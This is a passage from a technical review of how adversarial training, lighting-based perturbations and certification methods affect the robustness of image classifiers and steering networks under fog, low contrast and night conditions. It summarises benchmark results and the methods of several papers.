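Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation for this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies are broad variations, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies are fine detail, such as the grain of the asphalt. Yin and colleagues proposed that adversarial training makes a network rely more on low frequencies, so it performs better on corruptions that damage fine detail and worse on those that change the broad variations.

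To test this they drew what they call a Fourier heat map. For each frequency (i, j) they made a single wave pattern U of length 1, and added it to test images at a fixed strength v:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here r is +1 or −1, chosen at random for each colour channel. They measured the network's error rate on the altered images and plotted it as one point on the map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. Repeating this for every frequency shows which waves disrupt the network most. On CIFAR-10 they used a strength of 4 and averaged over 1,000 images.

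The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better at high frequencies and slightly worse at the very lowest. A second test used random noise limited to a band of frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network did much better with high-frequency noise.

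Dimming and contrast loss fall on the low-frequency side because of what they do to the pixels. Under the simple model x' = ax + b, the change to the image is

$$x' - x = (a-1)\,x + b$$

Adjusting an image's brightness and contrast adds a scaled copy of the image plus a constant. The constant has a frequency of zero, and photographs have most of their energy in low frequencies, so the change does too. Fog is similar because it adds a pale layer that varies slowly across the picture. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has equal energy at every frequency, so it has much more fine detail than a photograph.

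The most convincing evidence that relying on low frequencies can cause the trade-off seen in adversarial training comes from a network trained without it. Yin and colleagues put a filter that removed high frequencies in front of an ordinary network. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise, but fell from 82.3% to 69.2% on contrast and from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog.

The damage may also arise because adversarial training teaches the network to ignore faint edges. An adversary with a budget of 8 levels can brighten one side of an edge and darken the other, creating or removing a difference of up to 16 levels. Training against this adversary therefore rewards the network for ignoring differences of 16 levels or less. A car that differs from the road behind it by 60 levels is well above that limit, but at 15% contrast the difference falls to 9 levels. This would explain why the losses in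 the table grow so quickly at the last two severities. It would also be a problem at night, when a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from an unlit road by only a few levels.

### Where the frequency account fails

Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise made a network less accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues measured how much energy the fog corruption has at each frequency, generated random noise with the same profile, and trained a network on images with this "fog noise" added. The heat map improved at low frequencies as expected, but accuracy in fog fell at every severity, from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the most severe.

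They suggest this is because a network can fairly easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the information in photographs. Another likely reason is that fog noise resembles fog only on average. Real fog lightens the picture and reduces its contrast, while the noise adds random light and dark patches. Either way, a good heat map doesn't guarantee good performance in a condition with the same frequencies.

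The results on contrast are also less consistent than they seem from the single figure of 55.29%. The adversarially trained network averaged 77.0% over the five contrast levels both in the paper by Yin and colleagues and in the earlier study by Ford and colleagues. But the standard network averaged only 82.3% in the Yin paper, compared with 92.2% in the Ford paper. As a result, the adversarially trained network in the Yin paper scored only 5 points below the standard one on contrast, a smaller loss than the 9 points on clean images. The fog result is more consistent, with a loss of about 17 points in both papers.

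### Noise and low contrast at night

A night image has features of several of these corruptions, though none of them is night itself. It is dim, parts of it have little contrast, and it contains a lot of sensor noise. If the benchmark results carry over, adversarial training should help with the noise and hurt with the low contrast, so the net effect could be good or bad.

The net effect of adversarial training at night may depend on the camera as much as on the network. Suppose a pedestrian differs from the road by 9 levels, in an image where the noise has a standard deviation of 3. If the camera raises the gain fourfold, the difference becomes 36 levels and the noise 12. The pedestrian is no easier to distinguish from the noise, but the main problem is low contrast in the first image and noise in the second. Adversarial training might therefore hurt performance on the first and help on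 the second. This is an inference from separate results on noise and contrast. A team could test it by running its network, trained with and without adversarial training, on the same night scenes at different gain settings.

Compression can also make noisy images harder for a network to classify. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It correctly classified 57% of images with the strongest noise when they added the noise directly, but only 10% of the published versions, which had gone through JPEG compression after the noise was added. The two versions look almost identical to a person. A network that handles artificial noise may therefore still fail on recorded night footage, which has usually been compressed too.

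### Worse results on larger images

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-C, whose images are much larger than the 32-pixel-wide images in CIFAR-10. The networks, which came from other researchers, were less accurate than standard networks of the same depth on almost every type of corruption. The deeper adversarially trained network, a ResNet-152, also had extra layers for removing noise.

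| Corruption | ResNet-50: standard | ResNet-50: adversarial | ResNet-152: standard | ResNet-152: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 68.0% | 51.1% | 71.2% | 58.8% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |

The losses on fog and contrast are far bigger than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet version of the contrast corruption is harsher, leaving between 40% and 5% of the original contrast, which probably accounts for some of the difference. Accuracy under the brightness corruption again fell about as much as clean accuracy. The ResNet-50 lost 17 points on brightness and 15 on clean images.

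The noise result matters more for night driving because the clear gain on CIFAR-10 did not appear here. The ResNet-50 got worse in Gaussian noise, and the ResNet-152 stayed about the same. If noise is the reason to expect a benefit at night, these results don't support that expectation.

Rusak and colleagues then got much better results with a weaker adversary. A small generator network learns to produce the random noise that causes the most classification errors, but it has to draw the noise for each pixel independently and can't tailor it to the image. The classifier trains on this noise while the generator keeps adapting. Half of every batch stays clean, and a fifth uses noise from earlier versions of the generator so that the classifier stays robust to them. Starting from a ResNet-50 with standard training, this raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 39.2% to 51.1% and left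 clean accuracy almost unchanged, at 76.0%. Accuracy rose from 39% to 43% on contrast changes and from 68% to 70% on brightness changes, but fell from 46% to 44% on fog.

Training with an adversary doesn't have to reduce performance on light-related corruptions. A plausible reason is that independent noise can't form a convincing false edge, so the classifier is less likely to learn to ignore faint real ones. Keeping half of each batch clean may also have helped. Ordinary Gaussian noise, added to half of each batch at a carefully chosen strength, did nearly as well, averaging 49.4%, so most of the gain didn't require an adversary.

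### Choosing a smaller budget

Kireev and colleagues replied that these comparisons were unfair to adversarial training. Earlier researchers had mostly tested corruptions on networks trained with budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev and colleagues trained their own networks on CIFAR-10 with budgets from 0.1 to 16 levels. With the usual budget of 8, average accuracy on the corruptions was 73.8%, slightly below the 74.6% of standard training. With a budget of 1, it was 82.7%, and clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%.

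A large perturbation budget lowers accuracy on clean images, and this loss extends to corrupted ones. A small budget gives most of the benefit on noise and blur with a much smaller loss of accuracy. It also requires less computation than a large one, because a single search step is enough. This training took 1.3 hours, compared with 0.8 for standard training.

They did slightly better by limiting the ℓ2 distance in place of the change to each pixel. With a limit of 0.1, average accuracy reached 83.4%. The results for individual corruptions show what happened to the ones that involve light:

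| ℓ2 limit | Brightness | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 93.3% | 88.5% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 74.6% |
| 0.01 | 93.2% | 86.7% | 72.3% | 59.6% | 78.2% |
| 0.05 | 93.0% | 80.8% | 65.9% | 76.0% | 81.9% |
| 0.1 | 92.0% | 77.5% | 63.5% | 83.4% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 85.4% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 83.8% | 79.4% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 54.1% | 44.0% | 78.4% | 73.7% |

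At the limit with the best average, accuracy rose on twelve of the fifteen corruptions and fell on brightness, fog and contrast. Average accuracy on those three dropped from 86.1% to 77.7%, about as much as the overall average rose. The reply is correct about corruptions in general, but the overall average hides the drop that matters most for driving in different light, because the benchmark contains many kinds of noise and blur and only a few corruptions that resemble changes in light.

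Even the smallest limit in the table lowered accuracy on the contrast corruption by 4 points. The best limit for these three corruptions was zero, which is standard training. A team that chooses its limit by average accuracy across corruptions could therefore end up with a network that performs worse in poor light. It would do better to choose the limit using real images taken at dusk, and to include zero among the candidates.

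AdvProp, a variant that Kireev and colleagues tested for comparison, avoided most of the loss in fog. It trains on both clean and adversarial images but has separate normalisation layers for each, which rescale the signals inside the network. After training, only the layers for clean images stay in use. AdvProp scored 92.8% on brightness, 88.2% on fog and 77.0% on Gaussian noise, with an average of 82.9%, but it still fell to 68.6% on contrast. It looks like a better starting point than the plain method for a team that wants resistance to noise without losing much accuracy in fog, although it can take up to 50% longer to train.

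Training with small budgets can also make a network's confidence more accurate, which is useful if a planner relies on a detector's confidence. Kireev and colleagues measured the average gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training with a pixel budget of 1 reduced the gap from 16.6 percentage points to 10.8. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger images in 100 classes, the same kind of training widened the gap from 10.0 to 12.4.

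The accuracy gains also shrank on ImageNet-100. Average corruption accuracy was 47.5% for standard training, 47.7% with the best pixel budget and 48.4% with the best ℓ2 limit. So a well-chosen budget avoids the large losses that Rusak and colleagues found, but on these larger images it improves on standard training by less than one percentage point.

### Replacing pixel distance with perceptual distance

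ℓ2 distance is a poor guide to how different two images look. By that measure, the severest brightness corruption is more than five times as large as fairly mild shot noise (12.95 against 2.35), though a person would have no trouble with either. Kireev and colleagues therefore turned to LPIPS, a distance that compares the activations of a neural network on the two images:

$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_l \alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x) - \phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

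Here φ_l(x) is the output of layer l, and α_l is that layer's weight. The same two corruptions have similar LPIPS distances, 0.132 and 0.143. An adversary limited by LPIPS distance should be able to change brightness more than one limited by pixel distance.

Searching within such a budget is slow because there is no simple formula for bringing an image back inside it. Kireev and colleagues used a shortcut called relaxed LPIPS adversarial training, or RLAT. The adversary changes the outputs of several layers directly, as well as the input image, with a separate size limit for each. It computes the gradient of the loss at each place and takes one step of the maximum allowed length. The network then trains on the result. The method is "relaxed" because the altered activations don't have to be ones that an actual image could produce. Training took 1.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.4 hours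 for an earlier perceptual method.

RLAT raised average corruption accuracy to 84.1%, the highest among the adversarial methods Kireev and colleagues compared when each was used alone. Adding it to AugMix, a data augmentation method, gave a further gain. But RLAT did not help with changes of light. Accuracy was 91.5% on brightness, 76.7% on fog and 62.6% on contrast, each about a point below the result with an ℓ2 limit. This may be because the relaxation lets the adversary alter activations in ways no image could produce, so its changes need not resemble a change of light, even if the limit on their size would allow one.

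Kireev and colleagues also tested the ImageNet-100 networks on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult natural photographs. RLAT scored 6.3%, standard training 5.9%, and training with a pixel budget 5.0%. These photographs are difficult for reasons such as odd backgrounds and hidden objects, so this is not a test of lighting. The results suggest, however, that gains on simulated corruptions can disappear on real images.

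### Newer architectures

These results come from studies published between 2019 and 2021, almost all on convolutional networks that classify small images. Many newer driving models use vision transformers, often large ones with pre-trained features. Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that the frequency account needs some revision for them.

*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that attacks on vision transformers work mainly through low and middle frequencies, unlike attacks on convolutional networks. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined attacks on a vision transformer with standard training on ImageNet. It found that the transformer relied less on high frequencies than a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, and more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained transformer.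 The contrast Yin and colleagues drew between fine detail and broad pattern may therefore be due partly to the use of tiny images.

It is unclear what this means for changes in light. If attacks on a transformer use lower frequencies, adversarial training will include changes closer in frequency to dimming and fog, which might help. But in the fog-noise experiment, training on the right frequencies made performance in fog worse, so a closer match may not help.

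Low-frequency weakness seems avoidable in transformers. *FastDINOv2* (2025) describes a faster way to pre-train DINOv2, a successor to the DINO features that did well in Mallak and Maalouf's driving tests. The method starts with coarse image content and involves no adversary. On a Fourier heat map, the resulting network made far fewer errors than the ordinary version around the lowest frequencies, but it was more sensitive in a band between the middle and high frequencies.

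Training a transformer adversarially from scratch may not be practical. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), a transformer trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached barely 26% accuracy on its own training images after 40 epochs (passes through the data). The realistic option is to fine-tune a pre-trained network. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, using 10,000 images with either blur or random noise added. Despite the paper's title, its method did not search for the worst change. Training on blur or noise helped only with the type used in training, but did no harm. This is more encouraging than the older results, though blur and noise are a milder test than fog or contrast.

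Some recent papers still measure adversarial training by average corruption accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports an average improvement of 0.57 points over plain adversarial training across 19 corruptions. The average could rise by that much even if accuracy on contrast fell by 10 points, as long as accuracy on the other 18 corruptions improved by about 1.2 points each. Someone choosing a method for a driving model would need the separate figures for contrast, fog and brightness.

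The best recent evidence for pixel-level training comes from a test with recoloured images. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tested image classifiers against an attack that shifts colours in the same way across the whole picture, which resembles a change of light more than speckled noise does. A network trained with a pixel budget classified 67.8% of the attacked images correctly, although it had never trained on this attack. The figure was 33.9% for a network trained with an ℓ2 limit and 13.4% for one trained against small spatial distortions. Training with a pixel budget can therefore protect a network against some changes that affect a whole image at once. But the attack makes only limited colour shifts, and the heavy losses on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet came from much larger reductions in contrast.

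## Training against the worst brightness, contrast and colour

An adversary that can change each pixel only slightly can't reproduce real changes of light, a limitation that *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also describes. The obvious alternative is to let the adversary adjust the lighting through a few settings that apply to the whole image. It can then change pixels by 100 levels or more, but it can't change them independently.

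### Searching over a few lighting settings

The simplest settings are the contrast factor a and the brightness shift b in x' = ax + b, where x is a pixel value. Researchers also use gamma, saturation and hue. Gamma replaces x with 255(x/255)^γ. With γ = 2, a pixel value of 200 becomes 157 and 50 becomes 10, so dark areas lose a larger share of their brightness than bright ones. Changing saturation moves colours towards grey or away from it, and changing hue rotates them around the colour wheel.

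The training objective keeps its earlier form, except that the search now runs over settings instead of pixels:

$$\min_\theta \ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{p \in P}\ L\big(f_\theta(T_p(x_i)),\,y_i\big)$$

Here p is a list of settings, P is the range the adversary may use, and T_p(x_i) is the altered image.

As before, the range has to exclude changes that alter the right answer. Rotating the hue by a third of the colour wheel can turn a red traffic light green, and a network trained to label this image "red" learns to ignore the colour of traffic lights. Wide colour ranges allow strong attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which changes to hue and saturation cut the accuracy of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, which is worse than guessing. But lamps don't rotate every colour by the same angle, so learning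 to resist this attack may do little to help a network drive at night.

The gradient for each setting follows from the pixel gradient that FGSM and PGD use. If g_i is the gradient of the loss for pixel i, then at the original image

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \sum_i g_i x_i \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i g_i$$

The two-pixel steering model from earlier outputs 3.8 degrees for pixels of 100 and 60, where the driver steered 3.0, and its pixel gradient is (0.08, −0.032). The gradient for a, which multiplies both pixels, is 0.08 × 100 − 0.032 × 60 = 6.08, so raising a increases the error. If a can range from 0.4 to 1.1, following the gradient leads to a = 1.1, where the output is 4.18 degrees and the squared error is 1.39. The worst case is a = 0.4, where the output is 1.52 degrees and the squared error is 2.19. The gradient search misses it because dimming the image first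 reduces the error and only later increases it.

A grid search over eight values from 0.4 to 1.1 would find the worst case. This takes little compute with one or two settings, but eight values for each of five settings make 32,768 combinations per image.

Unlike pixel-level training, either search penalises a model whose output shrinks as the image gets dimmer. A model that outputs 2.28x₁/x₂ also gives 3.8 degrees here, and its output is the same for any value of a. Training against changes in a favours models of this kind.

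### Nine basic changes

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering*, applied a version of this method to networks that turn one camera image into a steering angle. They used nine basic changes: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to the red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness channels. Each channel can move in a darker or a lighter direction. For a brightness value v and a strength s between 0 and 1, the two directions are

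$$\text{darker: } v' = (1-s)\,v + 10s \qquad \text{lighter: } v' = (1-s)\,v + 255s$$

At s = 0.5, darkening changes brightness values of 200 and 50 to 105 and 30, and lightening changes them to about 228 and 153. Both changes halve the difference between the pixels, and the lighter one looks rather like fog.

A strength of 0.5 means different things for blur and for brightness, so Shen and colleagues needed a common scale. They chose the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of images differ. It passes both sets through Inception v3, a network trained on general photographs, and compares the features that come out. If these have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, then

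$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 on darkened ones, the FID is 3² + 2² = 13.

Shen and colleagues applied each change to the whole dataset at ten strengths (ten in each direction for the channels). They measured FID and steering accuracy at each strength, then kept five that were well spread out on both measures. Equal steps in the original setting can work badly. For lens distortion, they produce mostly severely distorted images, as Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2021) note in *Improving Robustness of Learning-based Autonomous Steering Using Adversarial Images*, an earlier version of the work.

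For the same increase in FID, changing the brightness channel reduced steering accuracy the most, while blur and noise reduced it the least. Because pixel-level adversarial training helped most clearly against noise and blur, this result supports training on brightness in particular.

### One round of selection

At the start of each round, the method tests the current network on validation images at every level of every change. For each of the nine changes it picks the level with the lowest accuracy. The network then trains on those nine altered datasets together with the clean one. The accuracies in this example are invented:

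| Change | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, darker | 88% | 70% | 58% | 54% | 52% |
| Brightness, lighter | 88% | 71% | 53% | 46% | 41% |
| Noise | 88% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 74% |

Brightness counts as one change, so the method picks the lowest of its ten scores, which is 41% at the lightest level. It picks level 5 for noise and one level for each of the seven other changes. With 10,000 clean images and nine altered copies of each, the network now trains on 100,000 images. If this raises accuracy to 76% at the lightest level but only to 60% at the darkest, and 60% is now the lowest brightness score, the next round uses the darkest images.

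Accuracy usually falls as a change gets stronger, so the method will often pick the strongest level available. The range of levels a team allows may therefore matter more than the search. The method is also a weaker adversary than one that picks the worst level for each image, because it applies the same level to every image in an altered dataset.

After these rounds, the method fine-tunes the model on clean images alone, stopping early if validation accuracy on clean and altered images combined starts to fall. On the larger of two Honda datasets, this stage reduced the drop in accuracy on clean images from 7.40 points to 2.55.

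### Results on recorded driving

Shen and colleagues trained on four real driving datasets: Audi, Honda, Waymo and SullyChen, a smaller public set made for steering. Their main network was the one that Bojarski and colleagues designed. They measured the share of predictions within 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees of the driver's steering angle, and averaged the six shares. This measure is lenient, since a network that is wrong by 10 degrees on every image still scores 50%.

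On SullyChen, the method raised clean accuracy by 2.12 points over standard training and made fewer errors on altered images than any other method compared. In the last three columns, standard training scores 100 and lower scores are better.

| Method | Change in clean accuracy (points) | Error, one trained change | Error, several changes combined | Error, unseen corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
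| All altered datasets at once | −0.44 | 51.34 | 75.84 | 81.51 |
| "Adversarial training" | −0.65 | 74.42 | 86.82 | 89.91 |
| MaxUp | −7.79 | 66.56 | 72.60 | 81.75 |
| AugMix | −5.23 | 67.49 | 68.38 | 87.79 |
| Shen and colleagues, without frequency input | 0.93 | 49.47 | 63.81 | 76.20 |
| Shen and colleagues, full method | 2.12 | 37.30 | 54.38 | 61.61 |

Much of the full method's advantage comes from giving the network the Fourier transform of each image as an extra input, rather than from the adversary. Without this input, error on unseen corruptions was 76.20, about 5 points lower than with training on all the altered datasets. Adding it lowered the error by another 15 points. Choosing the worst levels gained less than 2 points over using all of them on single changes, but 12 points on combined changes.

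The method in the row labelled "adversarial training" alters the statistics of features inside the network, not pixels, so this comparison doesn't show how lighting-based training performs against PGD on steering.

Clean accuracy rose in most of the other tests, by 2.48 points on the smaller Honda dataset, 5.98 on Audi and 20.34 on Waymo. The Waymo gain probably reflects a weak starting point, since AugMix, a method that mixes random image changes, also gained 18.27 points there. Clean accuracy fell by 2.55 points on the larger Honda dataset, and by 0.96 with ResNet-152, a much deeper network. The gain of 2.12 points on SullyChen is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 1.46.

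### How far the results apply to real light

Brightness was one of the changes in training, so the large gains on brightened and darkened images are not a test of unfamiliar light. They are still impressive:

| Brightness change | Training | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker | Standard | 88.5% | 69.4% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| Darker | Shen and colleagues | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.7% | 89.5% | 87.8% |
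| Lighter | Standard | 88.4% | 70.4% | 49.1% | 43.2% | 39.4% |
| Lighter | Shen and colleagues | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.0% | 84.4% | 76.4% |

The 87.8% at the darkest level shows how much a darkened image differs from a night image. If the brightness levels follow the scale that Shen and colleagues list for red and green, level 5 has s = 1 and every pixel has a brightness of 10. The network must then be steering by the remaining hue and saturation, which are differences of a few intensity values between red, green and blue. In a real image that dark, sensor noise would hide many of those differences.

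The "unseen" corruptions were simulated snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. They did not include night or low sun, and some resemble the changes used in training, as fog does the lighter brightness change. Even so, average accuracy in fog across five severities rose from 53.0% to 66.4%, whereas pixel-level training reduced accuracy in fog on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the choice of perturbation set seems to have made a difference.

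Training on brightness alone helped less with unseen corruptions, cutting the error only from 100 to 98.54, and it lowered clean accuracy by 3.33 points. None of the networks was used to drive a car, even in simulation.

A follow-up study, *Sensitivity-Informed Augmentation for Robust Segmentation* (Zheng, Clements and colleagues, 2024), tested on real night images, with poor results. It trained a segmentation network on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in clear conditions, using 24 basic image changes, including darker and lighter versions of each colour channel. When tested on ACDC, the network labelled more pixels correctly than any of the alternatives in fog (87.07%), rain (82.39%) and snow (76.91%). At night it labelled only 32.15% correctly, compared with 28.28% for a strong standard recipe and 55.14% for AutoAugment, which searches in advance for a good mix of ordinary image changes.

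Zheng and colleagues suggest that dark images were too rare, because each type of change appeared in only 1 in 25 training images. This may not be the whole reason, since RandAugment, which picks its changes at random, reached 54.44%. Their method had also moved away from worst-case training. It tested the network at several levels of each change but favoured the levels at which the network was already accurate. The result is therefore weak evidence against training on the worst brightness, but it does show that a method can lead on fog, rain and snow and still do badly at night.

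### Rendered light, projected light and shadows

A renderer, a program that computes an image from a 3D scene, lets the adversary move the light sources themselves. In a differentiable renderer, the program also computes how each pixel would change if the light changed slightly. For an image I made with lighting settings U, the chain rule then gives the gradient of the loss:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial U} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial U}$$

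Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, described light from all directions with 49 numbers for each of red, green and blue. These numbers are weights on smooth patterns, so the adversary can't produce the fine speckle of a pixel-level attack. They usually needed fewer than ten steps to find a light that fooled a classifier. This was harder when they restricted the light to realistic skies, which they described with only three settings.

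They then tested the method on 500 real photographs of oranges, lit by a projector in a laboratory. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and added either 100 rendered images under random light or 100 under adversarial light. The classifier with standard training identified 4.6% of the photographs correctly. Adding the images under random light raised this to 40.4%, and adding those under adversarial light raised it to 65.8%. Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images stayed at about 77% in all three cases.

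Testing on photographs gives better evidence than testing on simulated images, and adversarially chosen light raised the score 25 points more than random light did. But every photograph showed an orange, so a classifier that had become more inclined to answer "orange" would also have scored higher. The renderer assumed matt surfaces and distant lights, and left out light that bounces between objects. Headlights are close to the road, and many of the hardest reflections come from wet, shiny surfaces, so a renderer for night driving would need a more complete model of light.

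Shadows need less machinery. One can add a shadow to a photograph with

$$x' = x\,(1 - k\,m)$$

where m is 1 inside the shadow and 0 outside, and k is its darkness. A straight band of shadow across the road needs four settings: position, angle, width and darkness. If the shadow has a blurred edge, the adversary can search by gradient. With a hard edge, a pixel jumps from light to dark as the shadow moves, so a grid or random search is more reliable. The network trains on the worst shadow for each image and keeps the original label. Projected light works the same way, except that the adversary brightens part of the scene and may choose the pattern's colour.

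A shadow dark enough to hide the only visible lane marking can make the original label wrong. A shadow painted as a flat mask falls across a car and the road behind it as if they were one surface, while a real shadow follows the shape of each. A network could learn to ignore painted shadows without handling real ones any better, so the final test should use real shadows.

### Proving a bound over a range of brightness

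A search can miss the worst setting, as the gradient search did in the two-pixel example. With only a few settings, one can sometimes prove a limit on the network's output for every value in the range. Such a proof is called a certificate.

Bound propagation is one way to get a certificate. It follows a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to find a range that must contain the output. If the contrast factor a in the two-pixel model varies from 0.4 to 1.2, the true output varies from 1.52 to 4.56 degrees. A crude calculation that treats the pixels separately lets x₁ range from 40 to 120 and x₂ from 24 to 72, which gives 0.56 to 5.52 degrees. This range is correct but too wide, because the calculation includes images with one pixel bright and the other dark.

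Splitting the range of a makes the bound tighter. If we repeat the calculation for 0.4 to 0.8 and for 0.8 to 1.2, then combine the results, we get 1.04 to 5.04 degrees, which halves the excess on each side. Sixteen pieces would reduce the excess further. Splitting two settings into 16 pieces each takes 256 calculations, which is manageable, but splitting every pixel of even a small image this way would be impossible.

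Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, tested steering networks in the CARLA driving simulator. They trained a second network to compress each image to eight numbers and rebuild it, then checked the steering for whole regions of those numbers. They checked five properties, such as whether the network always steers in the correct direction on images of a turn. A ResNet-18 satisfied all five for brightness between 60% and 140% of the original, but failed two, including one about steering direction, when the range widened to 50–150%. A smaller network based on NVIDIA's failed one property even at 80–120%. Each successful check took less than a second.

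The proof covers only images that the second network can rebuild. A real camera image at 60% brightness may not be among them.

### Smoothing over brightness

Bound propagation becomes too slow or too loose for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the copies have random noise of standard deviation σ, and the winning answer has probability p, then the answer can't change as long as the image moves by less than

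$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 40 levels and p = 0.95, R is 66 levels.

*TSS* (2020) explains why ordinary smoothing, which adds separate noise to each pixel, is useless for changes in brightness. With this noise, the limit of 66 levels applies to the ℓ2 distance over the whole image. Brightening all 23,040 numbers in the small colour image from earlier by one level moves the image a distance of √23,040, or about 152, so the guarantee covers a brightness shift of only 0.43 levels. If each copy instead gets one random brightness shift that applies to every pixel, the same formula covers a shift of 66 levels.

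This works because two brightness shifts in a row are equivalent to a single shift. Changes in contrast combine in a similar way, but most kinds of blur don't, and *GSmooth* (2022) reports lower certified accuracy for them. Clipping also breaks the rule. Raising a pixel of 200 by 100 levels gives 255, and lowering it by 100 again gives 155, not 200. A certificate that ignores clipping therefore doesn't cover an overexposed sky.

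For an image classifier, *General Lipschitz* (2023) certified 62% of answers as correct for contrast from 0.6 to 1.4 and brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction. When the image could also move by up to 15 pixels, certified accuracy was 6%, even though the lighting range was half as wide. Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. At 7 milliseconds per image, processing a thousand copies of an image one after another would take 7 seconds, although a graphics processor can handle many at once.

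### From certified steering to driving

A certificate limits how much the output can change, but it doesn't guarantee that the original output was correct. For example, a steering network that always outputs zero would pass any test of stability under different light.

In *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a smoothed prediction to guarantee that a car stays stable. Their network estimates from an image how well the tyres grip the road. Smoothing turns the estimate into an interval, and the controller keeps the car stable for any grip within it. The proof assumes that the network's error on the original image has a known limit. A wider interval keeps the guarantee but makes the controller more cautious, and the car may even stop. The paper covers small pixel changes, but the same approach could use an interval that covers changes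 in brightness.

The most direct comparison between certificates and driving is from Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*. They recorded the same positions in CARLA under clear conditions and under fog, night or low sun, then blended each pair of images:

$$x(s) = x_{clear} + s\,(x_{changed} - x_{clear})$$

For s between 0 and 1, bound propagation gave the largest possible change in steering at each position. They averaged these changes along the route and compared the average with the error that would take the car out of its lane. A car with wheelbase L and speed v that holds a steering error Δδ for T seconds moves sideways by about

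$$y = \frac{v^2T^2}{2L}\,\Delta\delta$$

At 20 mph, an error of 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds uses up the 0.67 metres of room on either side of the car. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds to fit the highway tests and used the same value for a second road with tighter corners.

On the highway, the certificates matched the results of the drives in every case. A network trained only in clear conditions drove safely in fog but left its lane at night and in low sun. A network trained on all four conditions passed every test.

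The agreement was weaker on the second road. The network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night, but was not certified for either. The calculation let the strength of the condition vary from one position to the next, and some combinations exceeded the limit by about 20%, although no constant strength did.

The network trained in clear conditions left its lane in fog and in low sun, although its average steering change at full strength was only 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun. Ghalan and colleagues attribute the failures to the larger changes they found at intermediate strengths, up to 187% of the limit in low sun. But the failed drives were at full strength, so the intermediate values can't be the direct cause. More likely, errors to the left and right cancel in the average, and the recorded positions don't show how one mistake changes the next image. Nobody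 has yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths.

The average they calculate is a sum with one term for each of the 133 positions, so finding the worst strength separately at each position is enough. A grid of ten strengths would need only 1,330 runs of the network. They also emphasise that these strengths make 10¹³³ combinations, far too many to drive, but the calculation doesn't need to search them. The certificate's advantage over the grid is that it also covers the strengths in between.

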